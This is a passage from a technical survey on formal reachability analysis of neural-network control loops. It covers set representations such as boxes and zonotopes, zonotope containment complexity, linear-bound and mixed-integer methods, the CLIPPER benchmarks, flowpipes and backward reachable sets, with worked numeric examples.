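| 2 | 0.331, 0.522 | 0.984, 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.073, 0.127 | 0.987, 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.032, 0.041 | 0.985, 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.0003, 0.0002 | 0.983, 0.736 |

The propagated box settles near (0.99, 0.74), and at this rate it would take about 1,430 more steps to halve. This is the *wrapping effect*, which *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets* (Althoff and Krogh, 2011) describes as the "propagation of overapproximations through successive time steps".

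The second box is larger than necessary, even though the first is the smallest box that contains the reachable states. M maps the initial square to a thin parallelogram with corners ±(1.00, 0.71) and ±(0.18, 0.43). The parallelogram has an area of 0.61 and the box around it has an area of 2.85, so 79% of the box consists of states that the loop cannot be in. One of these is the corner (1.00, −0.71). At the next step, M maps the true corner (1.00, 0.71) to (0.33, 0.52) but the false corner to (0.98, 0.74), which alone makes the second box almost as large as the first.

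Rotation alone does not explain this, although people usually blame it. In suitable coordinates, each step of M turns the state by about 55° and multiplies its length by 0.433. A box around a square turned by 55° is 1.39 times as wide as the square, and 1.39 × 0.433 is only 0.60, so with rotation and scaling alone the boxes would still shrink. In the original coordinates, M also stretches one direction by a factor of 1.015 and squeezes the perpendicular one by 0.185. In the true loop, the rotation turns the parallelogram's long axis away from the stretched direction before the next step. The box does not preserve the parallelogram's orientation, and its false corner lies within 9° of the stretched direction.

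A common remedy is to split the initial square into smaller boxes, but this helps only in proportion to the number of pieces per axis. Four boxes, each half as wide, settle at half the size. Getting below 0.01 this way would take 99 pieces per axis, or 9,801 boxes.

A shape that is closed under affine maps avoids the problem. As a zonotope, the initial square has the generators (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). After k steps, the generators are the images of these two under Mᵏ, so there are still only two and the set is exact. Ellipsoids and polytopes in vertex form can also rotate with the map. Even boxes work if their axes follow the coordinates in which M is a scaled rotation, because they then shrink by a factor of 0.60 per step.

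If a disturbance has a generator for each of the two state variables, the zonotope gains two generators per step and has 202 after 100 steps. Tools limit the number by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one, but wrapping returns in a milder form if they propagate that enclosure. For linear systems, Althoff and Krogh's algorithm avoids wrapping by propagating the effects of the initial set and of the inputs separately. It encloses the input effects in boxes only when adding them up, and never multiplies those boxes by the matrix.

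### Passing a ReLU

Boxes and zonotopes lose accuracy at different steps of a ReLU network, which alternates affine maps with ReLUs. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it maps a box to another box, but an affine map generally does not. Zonotopes remain zonotopes under affine maps, but ReLU can bend them. For example, ReLU turns the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is a zonotope, into an L made of the segments from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Because the L is not convex, neither a zonotope nor any other convex shape can represent it exactly.

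The shape also has to record how the network's output depends on the state. For starts in [0, 2], the one-dimensional loop produced a false alarm because a box allowed the state 2 to occur with the input 0. The true pairs (x, u) form two segments, from (0, 0) to (1, −1) and on to (2, −1). Here is what different shapes around these pairs give for the next state 1.5x + u:

- A box gives [−1, 3].
- A zonotope, the parallelogram with −0.5x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x, gives [−0.5, 2].
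- A polytope, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (2, −1), gives the exact answer, [0, 2].

The zonotope is not exact, but it already proves that the next state cannot exceed 2.

Hybrid zonotopes can store the two segments exactly. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) represents whole ReLU networks this way and uses the representation to compute exact backward reachable sets. Each hidden neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons. The two-neuron network has two binary factors, so its hybrid zonotope is a union of up to 2² = 4 constrained zonotopes, one of which is empty because no state has the fourth activation pattern. Analysing the set can still take exponential time, since even checking whether a hybrid zonotope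 is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, make the trade-off adjustable by limiting the number of binary factors. To stay within the limit, they rank the neurons that can switch by a triangle-area score and replace some of them with convex enclosures.

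### Testing whether one set contains another

A proof ends by checking a property of the computed sets, and this check may require a lot of computation even when the chosen shape makes the sets easy to compute. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that operations on constrained zonotopes are typically very efficient, but analysing the resulting sets often requires numerical optimisation.

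Containment is easiest when the outer set is a polytope in half-space form. The inner set lies inside it exactly when it satisfies each inequality hᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, so it is enough to maximise hᵢᵀx over the inner set for every i. For a zonotope with centre c and generators gⱼ, the maximum has a formula, and the test is

hᵢᵀc + Σⱼ |hᵢᵀgⱼ| ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Containment can be much harder to test when the inner polytope is in half-space form and the outer one is in vertex form. Sadraddini and Tedrake cite a result by Freund and Orlin that this problem is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP. When the answer is no, a single point of the inner polytope that lies outside the outer one is a short proof. The other three combinations of the two forms take only polynomial time.

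Kulmburg and Althoff prove that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, even if the inner one is a cube. They measure the distance of a point p from the centre of the outer zonotope as the smallest factor by which that zonotope can be scaled and still contain p. A linear program computes this distance for one point. The outer zonotope contains the inner one exactly when the distance is at most 1 everywhere on the inner one. Because the distance is a convex function, its maximum is at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners, but a zonotope with m generators can have up to 2ᵐ of them.

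Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the problem is itself a question about neural networks. Let one zonotope be the sum of the segments from 0 to aᵢ, and another the sum of the segments from 0 to bⱼ. In a direction x, the first extends as far as Σᵢ ReLU(aᵢᵀx) and the second as far as Σⱼ ReLU(bⱼᵀx). The first lies inside the second exactly when

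Σᵢ ReLU(aᵢᵀx) − Σⱼ ReLU(bⱼᵀx) ≤ 0 for every x.

The left side is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so testing containment means checking whether that network ever has a positive output. Algorithms can do this in polynomial time for any fixed dimension, but Froese and colleagues prove that the exponent must grow with the dimension, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time). Under that hypothesis, listing the corners is essentially the best exact method.

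These are worst-case results, and in practice tools often use a sufficient test by Sadraddini and Tedrake. If both zonotopes have the same centre and generator matrices G (inner) and H (outer), the test requires a matrix Γ with G = HΓ, so that each inner generator is a combination of outer ones. If the absolute values in each row of Γ add up to at most 1, no point in the inner zonotope needs more than the full length of any outer generator, so the outer zonotope contains the inner one. A linear program finds the Γ that minimises the largest of these row sums.

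If that smallest value is above 1, containment may still hold. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove that containment is impossible if the value exceeds √m, where m is the number of generators of the inner zonotope. With 16 inner generators, the test is therefore inconclusive in general for values between 1 and 4. If the outer zonotope is a parallelotope, a possibly slanted box with as many generators as dimensions, the test is exact. For the initial square and its image under M, Γ equals M and the largest row sum is 0.655 + 0.460 = 1.115. The square therefore does not contain its image, and its sides would have to be 11.5% longer to contain that same image.

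Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, give a randomised algorithm that estimates how far the inner zonotope can grow while staying inside the outer set. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of order √(d/log d), which depends on the dimension d instead of the number of generators. They call this the best factor known for two explicitly given zonotopes. It is also the best possible for a polynomial-time algorithm that can only test whether individual points belong to the outer set. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, instead search the corners efficiently, or sample to confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability. A sampled point outside the outer set disproves containment, but sampling can only show that containment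 is probable, not prove it.

For ellipsoids, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff give an exact test, a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices that solvers handle in polynomial time).

### Which shape to use

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), who introduced constrained zonotopes, list how convenient a set is for its end use among the considerations in choosing a shape. A workable rule for loop verification is to choose the shape of the outer set in each containment test based on the claim, and the shape of the inner set based on the dynamics and the dimension.

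For a claim about a finite horizon, the outer set is the constraint set or the goal. Specifications usually give these as linear inequalities, so it is best to keep them in half-space form, which makes the test easy. For invariance, a polytope in half-space form is a good choice for Ω, with a zonotope or a union of polytopes for its image F(Ω). For convergence, ellipsoids and other sublevel sets of a function V are natural because V can also be used to prove stability. For finding what the best admissible input could achieve, unions of boxes are practical when the system has only a few state variables.

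The dynamics then narrow the choice for the reachable sets:

- With a linear plant, zonotopes are a good default. Star sets or hybrid zonotopes are worth their cost when the enclosures at the ReLUs cause false alarms.
- With a nonlinear plant the sets curve, which favours polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models.
- Boxes are the fastest option, but it is worth computing the largest eigenvalue of |M| first, where M is the loop's matrix near the equilibrium. If it is close to 1 or above, unsplit boxes will not follow the loop to its equilibrium.

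General polytopes are mostly impractical for systems with more than a few states. On randomly generated linear systems, Althoff and Krogh measured 0.02 seconds per step for polytopes when the system had two states and 14.8 seconds when it had four. Zonotopes took about a thousandth of a second in both cases, and 5.1 seconds with 1,000 states. Computers have become faster since 2011, but the computation time for polytopes still grows exponentially with the number of states.

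Current tools combine several shapes. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network's output. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax has one algorithm for boxes and another for polytopes in half-space form.

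## Computing where the system can go

A forward calculation takes a set containing every state the loop can be in at step k and computes a set containing every state it can be in at step k + 1. The network is usually the harder part of this calculation. Methods for handling it differ mainly in how much of the link between the state x and the input u = N(x) they keep, which largely determines how close the computed sets stay to the true ones.

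Let the one-dimensional loop start in [0, 1.5]. Since F is increasing, the endpoints give the true reachable sets R₁ = [0, 1.25] and R₂ = [0, 0.875]. Both lie well inside the constraint set [−3, 3].

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic does ordinary calculations with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], multiplying by a negative number swaps the endpoints, and a ReLU acts on each endpoint separately. Everett places interval arithmetic at the fast, conservative extreme of the available methods.

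For the network N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) with x in [0, 1.5], the first ReLU lies in [1, 2.5] and the second in [0, 0.5]. Combining these ranges puts the output u in [−1.5, 0.5], but the true range is [−1, 0]. An output of 0.5 is impossible because the first ReLU would have to equal 1, which requires x = 0, while the second equals 0.5, which requires x = 1.5.

Writing the same function differently removes this error. Karg and Lucia clip a network's output to the input limits by appending two nested ReLU layers, and in that form the network is

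N(x) = −1 + ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)).

Here x appears only once, and interval arithmetic gives exactly [−1, 0]. But x appears again in the plant equation. With 1.5x in [0, 2.25] and u in [−1, 0], the next state lies in [−1, 2.25]. One more step gives [−2.5, 4.375], a false alarm like the earlier one from [0, 2].

The cause is again that the method treats the x in the plant and the x in the network as two unrelated numbers. This is especially harmful in a feedback loop, where the controller cancels part of the plant's motion. In the equilibrium region, u = −x cancels most of 1.5x, so the true set halves in width at every step. Interval arithmetic instead turns [a, b] into [1.5a − b, 1.5b − a], which is 2.5 times as wide. Stronger correction makes the computed set grow even faster.

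### Linear bounds

Linear bounds enclose the network's output between two affine functions of the state x, so the plant's x terms can still cancel with those in the bounds.

A neuron that is always on or always off over the current set needs no approximation. If the argument z of a neuron ranges over [l, h] with l < 0 < h, the neuron is *undecided*, and the relaxation is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

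The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, h]. Because the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the kink at 0 and stays below the graph on both sides.

For x in [0, 1.5], the first neuron is always on, so the network reduces to N(x) = −x + ReLU(x − 1). The argument of the second neuron ranges over [−1, 0.5], so its upper line is x/3. With α = 0, this gives −x ≤ N(x) ≤ −2x/3. Adding 1.5x gives

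0.5x ≤ F(x) ≤ 5x/6.

The lower function is at least 0 on [0, 1.5] and the upper one is at most 1.25, so the computed set is [0, 1.25], which is the true set. At the next step, x − 1 ranges over [−1, 0.25] and the upper line becomes 0.2x. Then F(x) ≤ 0.7x, so the computed set is [0, 0.875], which is also exact.

| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1.25] | [−1, 2.25] | [0, 1.25] |
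| 2 | [0, 0.875] | [−2.5, 4.375] | [0, 0.875] |
| 3 | [0, 0.4375] | [−4.75, 7.5625] | [0, 0.4375] |

The best α depends on the quantity being bounded. At the first step, the lower bound on the next state is −α, so α = 0 is best. For the network's output alone, α = 0 gives a lower bound of −1.5, while α = 1 gives the exact value, −1. The α-CROWN algorithm therefore optimises the slopes for each quantity it bounds. Since every α between 0 and 1 is valid, stopping the optimisation early gives a looser bound that is still correct.

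For a network with several layers, the basic algorithm, CROWN, works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each undecided neuron by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only x remains.

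*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* combines these bounds with a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu. To bound the next state in a direction a, the method uses the network's upper bound for each input with a positive coefficient in aᵀB and the lower bound for the others. The result is a single affine function mᵀx + n. Its maximum over a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ is

mᵀc + Σᵢ |mᵢ|rᵢ + n,

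so no optimisation solver is needed. On a two-state system over five steps, this formula reduced the runtime from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds compared with a linear-programming solver, with identical sets.

The same paper measured how much the error falls when the bounds on the network's output are kept as functions of x. The test used a double integrator (a mass whose acceleration the controller sets) and a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The error was the area of the computed box divided by that of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1. When CROWN first bounded the network's output and the calculation then allowed any output in that range at any state, the error was 654,556. Keeping the linear bounds as functions of x reduced it to 1,590. Both versions used CROWN and took about 0.02 seconds, so the reduction by a factor of about 400 came from keeping x.

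An area 1,591 times too large is still a poor result. Reach-SDP, a slower method based on semidefinite programming, had a lower error, 207, but took 42.57 seconds, and over 800 seconds for a network with ten hidden layers. Linear bounds took less than 0.75 seconds for that network, and about 25 seconds for a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station.

### Exact optimisation along chosen directions

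An exact calculation has to decide whether each neuron is on or off. Karg and Lucia encode a ReLU with argument z and output y using one binary variable t and a large constant M:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + Mt, y ≤ M(1 − t), t ∈ {0, 1}.

With t = 0, the first and third constraints force y = z, so the neuron is on. With t = 1, the second and fourth force y = 0, so it is off. These constraints, the equations of a linear plant and the inequalities for the initial set together form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). For initial states in [0, 1.5], maximising the next state gives 1.25 and minimising it gives 0.

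Karg and Lucia require M to exceed the largest possible output of any neuron, but M must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative argument, since an off neuron has to satisfy 0 ≤ z + M. Suppose the loop starts in [−3, 0]. No neuron's output exceeds 1 there, so M = 1.1 meets their condition. But the second neuron's argument is x − 1, so with this M the encoding rules out every x below −0.1. The solver would report next states in [−0.05, 0] and miss that −3 leads to −3.5. An M that is too small can therefore produce a false proof that an unsafe loop is safe.

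An M that is too large slows the solver but does not change the answer. Solvers let t take fractional values so that they can discard groups of on-off combinations early. If each neuron has its own constants, −l in the third constraint and h in the fourth, eliminating a fractional t leaves exactly the chord from the previous section. For the second neuron on [0, 1.5], the chord bounds the output at z = 0 by 1/3, while M = 10 bounds it only by 5. It therefore helps to bound each neuron's argument first, which is the "bounds tightening" in the title of *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024). That paper also uses such programs to find the largest error a network makes when imitating a conventional controller.

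Each program gives the exact extent of the reachable set in one direction. With n states, 2n programs give the smallest box around the set, and adding directions gives a polytope that fits more closely. The polytope equals the reachable set only if that set is itself a polytope whose faces are perpendicular to the chosen directions. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Everett notes that exact solutions often take too long to compute for networks of a reasonable size.

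If the plant is nonlinear, its equations must also be approximated. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) rewrites them as a chain of one-variable functions. For example, it splits sin(x² + y − log z) into separate variables for x², log z, x² + y − log z, and the sine. It bounds each function above and below with piecewise-linear functions, which a MILP can represent, and turns products into sums of logarithms. Its successor, OvertPoly (*Polyhedral Enclosures*, 2025), solves an integer program for each bound on each state variable, using dependency graphs to leave unneeded parts of the model out of each program.

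### Several steps at once

Even an exact one-step method can produce poor sets over many steps. Sidrane and colleagues call a calculation *concrete* if it stores an explicit set, such as a box, after every step and starts the next step from that set. A *symbolic* calculation keeps the equations of several steps together and computes an explicit set only at the end.

For the two-state loop x⁺ = Mx from the discussion of wrapping, an exact solver that restarts from a box at every step gives a box after ten steps that is still about as large as the initial set. If the solver treats all ten steps as one problem, the final box is less than a thousandth as wide.

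The symbolic approach requires solving a larger MILP, with a copy of the network for every step and one binary variable per neuron and step. The two-neuron network needs 40 binary variables for 20 steps, and a network with 100 neurons needs 5,000 for the 50 steps of the cruise control benchmark. Sidrane and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. One of their schedules runs the calculation symbolically for 5 steps, then 10, then 5, and stores a box after each of the first two runs. *TTT* (2024) presents an algorithm that chooses the mixture automatically.

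Symbolic calculations still depend on concrete ones, because relaxing a neuron at step 2 requires a range for the state at step 1. In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic gives x₁ the range [−1, 2.25]. The second neuron's argument then ranges over [−2, 1.25], and its chord gives x₂ ≤ 0.885x₁ + 0.385. Linear bounds also give x₁ ≤ 5x₀/6, so x₂ is at most 1.49. This bound is much tighter than the 4.375 from interval arithmetic, but still above the true maximum of 0.875. If the range for x₁ is instead [0, 1.25], from linear bounds, the same calculation gives exactly 0.875.

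*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compares joint and step-by-step propagation of linear bounds for a neural network that models the dynamics. Joint propagation gave slightly tighter sets over ten steps, but the paper's step-by-step implementation was about 100 times faster. The step-by-step sets kept a linear dependence on the initial state, so they lost less tightness than boxes would have.

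A solver can check whether the loop can reach an unsafe set without computing reachable sets explicitly. It searches for an initial state whose trajectory enters the unsafe set, and proving that none exists verifies the property. Sidrane and colleagues find that this search produces fewer false alarms than computing sets, but that computing sets keeps long horizons tractable and gives a better idea of how the system evolves.

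### Splitting the initial set

Relaxations are tighter on smaller sets, so a tool can divide the initial set, propagate each piece and take the union of the results. Dividing [0, 1.5] into [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] reduces the two-step interval result from [−2.5, 4.375] to [−1.5, 1.75], which removes the false alarm. But division only delays the problem, because each piece still grows by a factor of 2.5 per step in the equilibrium region and is about 9,500 times its initial width after ten steps.

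Splitting helps more when the underlying method already keeps the dependence on x. In the double-integrator experiment, dividing the initial set into 16 pieces reduced the error of linear bounds from 1,590 to 34 and took 0.263 seconds. Reach-SDP without splitting took 160 times as long and had six times the error. Reach-SDP with splitting had the smallest error, 12, but took 670 seconds.

These pieces formed a uniform grid. A simulation-guided scheme in the same paper instead splits pieces only where that seems useful. It simulates the system from random starting states and draws a box around the resulting states at each step. It then repeatedly bisects the piece whose computed sets extend furthest beyond those boxes, and stops splitting a piece once its sets lie inside them. The simulations only decide where to split, so the final sets are still guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

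Splitting is less effective in high dimensions because the number of pieces in a grid grows exponentially with the number of states. Shen and Chou tested a ten-joint robot arm with 40 states. Dividing its initial set into 512 pieces narrowed the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip from 0.841 to 0.735, while 100,000 simulations covered a range of 0.480.

### Branch-and-bound and CLIPPER

*Branch-and-bound* splits only the parts of a problem that remain undecided. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems that starts with just the whole problem. It takes one and computes bounds. If the bounds prove the property, it drops the subproblem, and if it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and adds both halves to the list.

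A verifier can split the initial set, or it can split on an undecided neuron by fixing it as on in one half and off in the other. In the one-dimensional example, fixing the second neuron divides [0, 1.5] at x = 1, and the network is exactly affine on each side. Verifiers for networks outside a feedback loop use both kinds of split and process many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

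In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues extend this approach to feedback loops with an algorithm, CLIPPER. It represents the whole horizon as one graph, with a copy of the plant and the network for each step. For each nonlinear term in the plant, CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's piecewise-linear enclosure over a grid of states and replaces it with one affine function above and one below. The slopes can be chosen freely, and the algorithm shifts each function until it is on the correct side of the enclosure at every grid point. The plant then has the same kind of bounds as the network, so CLIPPER can propagate linear bounds through both.

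CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate step, which has no counterpart for a network in isolation. In the one-dimensional calculation that gave x₂ ≤ 1.49, the second neuron was undecided because x₁ ranged over [−1, 2.25]. Splitting x₁ at 1 decides the neuron on both sides. For x₁ ≤ 1, the next state is 0.5x₁, which is at most 0.5. For x₁ ≥ 1, it is 1.5x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.875 because x₁ is at most 1.25, and the bound is exact again. CLIPPER chooses where to split by using gradients to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound.

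Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the 12 problems in the 2025 ARCH-COMP suite. They count 10 as solved. Four of these have specifications that do not hold, and for them "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER verified six of the eight specifications that do hold. The table gives the times in seconds for those eight, with a dash for an inconclusive result.

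| Problem (states, steps) | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6, 50) | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator (4, 20) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle (4, 50) | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control (6, 30) | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard network (4, 30) | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust network (4, 30) | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | unsupported |
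| Quadrotor (12, 50) | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking (4, 40) | – | – | – | unsupported |

CLIPPER improves most clearly on OvertPoly, whose exact encoding requires ReLU networks and becomes slow on larger problems. CLIPPER was 50 times faster than OvertPoly on the unicycle and about 800 times faster on the cart. Its lead over CORA is smaller. CLIPPER verified six specifications and CORA verified five, and CORA was faster on three of the five that both verified.

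CORA also computed the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. It stores sets as zonotopes, which can tilt with the motion, while CLIPPER reports axis-aligned boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think this probably explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's turning rotates the set. CLIPPER has to split more often to compensate. But CORA was inconclusive on attitude control and on a 12-state aircraft for which CLIPPER computed the sets. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation zonotopes require in higher dimensions.

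In an ablation with a fixed budget of 96 subproblems, splitting intermediate states reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, compared with splitting only the initial set. The runs took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The gain is useful but modest, because these volumes are in four and six dimensions and the sets were only about 8% narrower along each axis.

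CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. On the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were undecided in the first concrete pass, and most of the error came from the plant. The results therefore give little evidence of how well CLIPPER would handle a large network with many undecided neurons.

### Motion between commands

Sets computed only at the sampling instants, when the controller sends a new command, do not cover the motion in between. A mass on a spring with a period of one second, released from position 1, is back at 1 after every whole second but at −1 halfway through. A *flowpipe* is a set that contains every state the system reaches over a time interval, including those between samples.

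To compute a reachable set, tools usually alternate between the network and the plant. At each sampling instant, they bound the network's output, which is the command sent to the plant. They then hold the command constant and follow the plant's differential equation until the next instant, usually in several shorter time steps. Shen and Chou keep the command u fixed by adding it to the state with the equation u̇ = 0, which preserves the command's dependence on the state throughout the interval.

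For each time step, a common method first finds an approximate solution and then proves a bound on its error. It rewrites the equation ẋ = f(x) as

x(τ) = x(0) + ∫₀^τ f(x(s)) ds.

Picard iteration improves an approximate solution by substituting it into the right side of the integral equation. After a few rounds, the tool has a polynomial in the initial state and time. It then adds a trial error interval to the polynomial and substitutes the result once more. If the new error lies inside the trial interval, the true solution differs from the polynomial by an amount within that interval. If not, the tool tries a larger interval.

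For the one-dimensional plant, the rule x⁺ = 1.5x + u is the exact result of following ẋ = a(x + 2u), with a = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, for one unit of time with u held constant. With w = x + 2u, the equation becomes ẇ = aw, and for starts in [0, 1.5] the network's commands put w(0) in [−1, 0]. Over a time step of 0.1, the approximate solution is w(0)(1 + aτ). If the guessed error is ±0.001, one more substitution returns an error of at most about 0.00086, which proves the guess. A guess of ±0.0005 fails because the returned error can be about 0.00084.

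A Taylor model is a polynomial with an error interval. *POLAR* (2021) explains that a flowpipe built from Taylor models contains the reachable states and also records how each depends on the initial state. Four of the seven tools compared in *POLAR-Express* (2023) use Taylor models, alone or with other shapes.

Converting the Taylor model to intervals before bounding the network loses that dependence, and according to Shen and Chou, related tools typically do this. Their tool, DiffReach, passes the linear part of the Taylor model into CROWN and gets another linear Taylor model back. This requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, which reduces accuracy somewhat. In the one-dimensional example, the lower line's α would have to equal the chord's slope of 1/3, which would widen the first computed set from [0, 1.25] to [−0.33, 1.25].

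On a quadrotor model, Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax, which propagates intervals. Immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser and grew to infinite size in up to 95% of runs. In a separate test of refinements, dividing the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of DiffReach's sets from 91.94 to 27.56. The time rose only from 0.0021 to 0.0048 seconds because the pieces were processed in parallel.

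DiffReach also handled six coupled quadrotors with 72 states in total. It computed sets for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each in about 0.2 seconds. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the range of 100,000 simulated runs. Since simulations can miss extreme states, the true excess may be smaller.

Long horizons remain difficult in continuous time. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a single quadrotor up to fivefold, 42% of the runs ended with sets of infinite size. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24%.

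## Computing the states that lead to failure or to the goal

A backward calculation starts from a target, either the failure states or the goal, and finds the states that lead there. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why running the network in reverse does not work in general. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input up to 0, so an output of 0 does not determine the input. A layer's weight matrix may also have no inverse. In the one-dimensional loop, the network outputs −1 at every state x ≥ 1, so reversing that output gives an unbounded set of states.

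The whole loop can be reversible even if the network is not. F increases with x, so every state has exactly one predecessor. The plant's term 1.5x distinguishes states even when the network gives them the same command. The methods below therefore look for states x whose command N(x) takes the plant into the target, and never invert the network by itself.

### The two backward sets in the one-dimensional loop

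Verifying that a system avoids failure requires an outer approximation of the states that may reach a failure state (the *may-reach set*), while verifying that it reaches a goal requires an inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal (the *must-reach set*).

In the one-dimensional loop, a state fails within k steps if |x| is above 2 + (2/3)ᵏ, because each backward step multiplies the threshold's distance from 2 by 2/3. If the goal is [−0.5, 0.5], the states that reach it in one step are exactly those in [−1, 1], because the loop halves every state in that interval. Each further backward step multiplies the boundary's distance from 2 by 2/3, so the states that reach the goal within k steps are those with |x| at most 2 − (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹.

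| Steps | Fails if \|x\| is above | Reaches the goal if \|x\| is at most | The same two limits with a disturbance of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.667 | 1 | 2.6 and 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.444 | 1.333 | 2.333 and 1.133 |
| 3 | 2.296 | 1.556 | 2.156 and 1.356 |
| 10 | 2.017 | 1.974 | 1.821 and 1.774 |

Without a disturbance, the two limits converge to 2 from both sides. The states between them are undecided after k steps, and this gap shrinks by a third with every step. Deciding the state 1.99 takes 13 steps. The state 2 is never decided because it is an equilibrium, so it neither fails nor reaches the goal.

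The direction of rounding matters. Rounding 2.296 up to 2.3 would leave out the state 2.298, which fails at step 3. Rounding 1.556 up to 1.6 would add the state 1.6, from which the system is still at 0.65 after three steps.

With the disturbance, both limits converge to 1.8 instead. The loop is certain to reach the goal eventually from any state closer to 0 than 1.8, and certain to fail from any state beyond 2.2. In between, the outcome depends on the disturbance.

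When an algorithm replaces the loop with an enclosure, the enclosure allows several next states for each state, so the may-reach and must-reach sets of a target differ even without a disturbance.

### Backprojection with forward tools

For linear plants, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* included a formula for inner approximations of the backprojection set (the states that the network's own commands take into the target), but obstacles need outer ones. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, presented an algorithm for these, and Rober and colleagues extended it to nonlinear plants. One backward step works as follows:

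1. If the plant is nonlinear, enclose it between piecewise-linear functions over an *operating region*, a set assumed to contain every state the system could be in.
2. Ignore the network and allow any command within the input limits. Minimise and maximise each state variable, subject to the next state lying in the target. The results form a box.
3. Bound the network's output over this box, using linear bounds or a MILP encoding as in a forward calculation.
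4. Minimise and maximise each state variable again, now with the bounds on the network in place of the input limits.

The network only ever processes sets in the forward direction. The optimisation in step 4 does the reversing.

Suppose the one-dimensional loop also has to avoid the band [0.6, 0.8]. The states that enter it in one step are those in [1.067, 1.2]. With commands of magnitude up to 1.2, step 2 gives the box [−0.4, 1.333]. On this box the first neuron is always on and the second is undecided. Bounding the second neuron by its chord from above, and by both 0 and x − 1 from below, gives

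max(0.5x, 1.5x − 1) ≤ F(x) ≤ 0.692x + 0.077.

The next state can lie in the band only if the lower bound is at most 0.8 and the upper bound is at least 0.6. The states that meet both conditions form the interval [0.756, 1.2], a usable outer set that contains the true set but is more than three times as wide. If the band were a goal, both bounds would have to lie inside it. No state satisfies that, so the same bounds on the network give an empty inner set.

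Over several steps, keeping the constraints of all the steps together is again tighter than restarting from a box at each step. On a double integrator, keeping them together reduced the error, measured as for the forward sets, from 24.5 to 2.97, the reduction of up to 88% that Rober and colleagues reported in their first paper.

Splitting the box from step 2 also helps, but a uniform grid wastes effort on pieces far from the true set. Rober and colleagues therefore first sample the box and draw a smaller box around the samples that reach the target. Splitting inside this smaller box gains nothing, because the final answer has to contain all of it. The algorithm instead splits the piece that extends furthest from the smaller box, and stops splitting pieces from which the target is unreachable. For a six-state quadrotor, a uniform grid needed five parts per axis, or 15,625 pieces, and took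 1,365 seconds, while guided splitting took 28 seconds.

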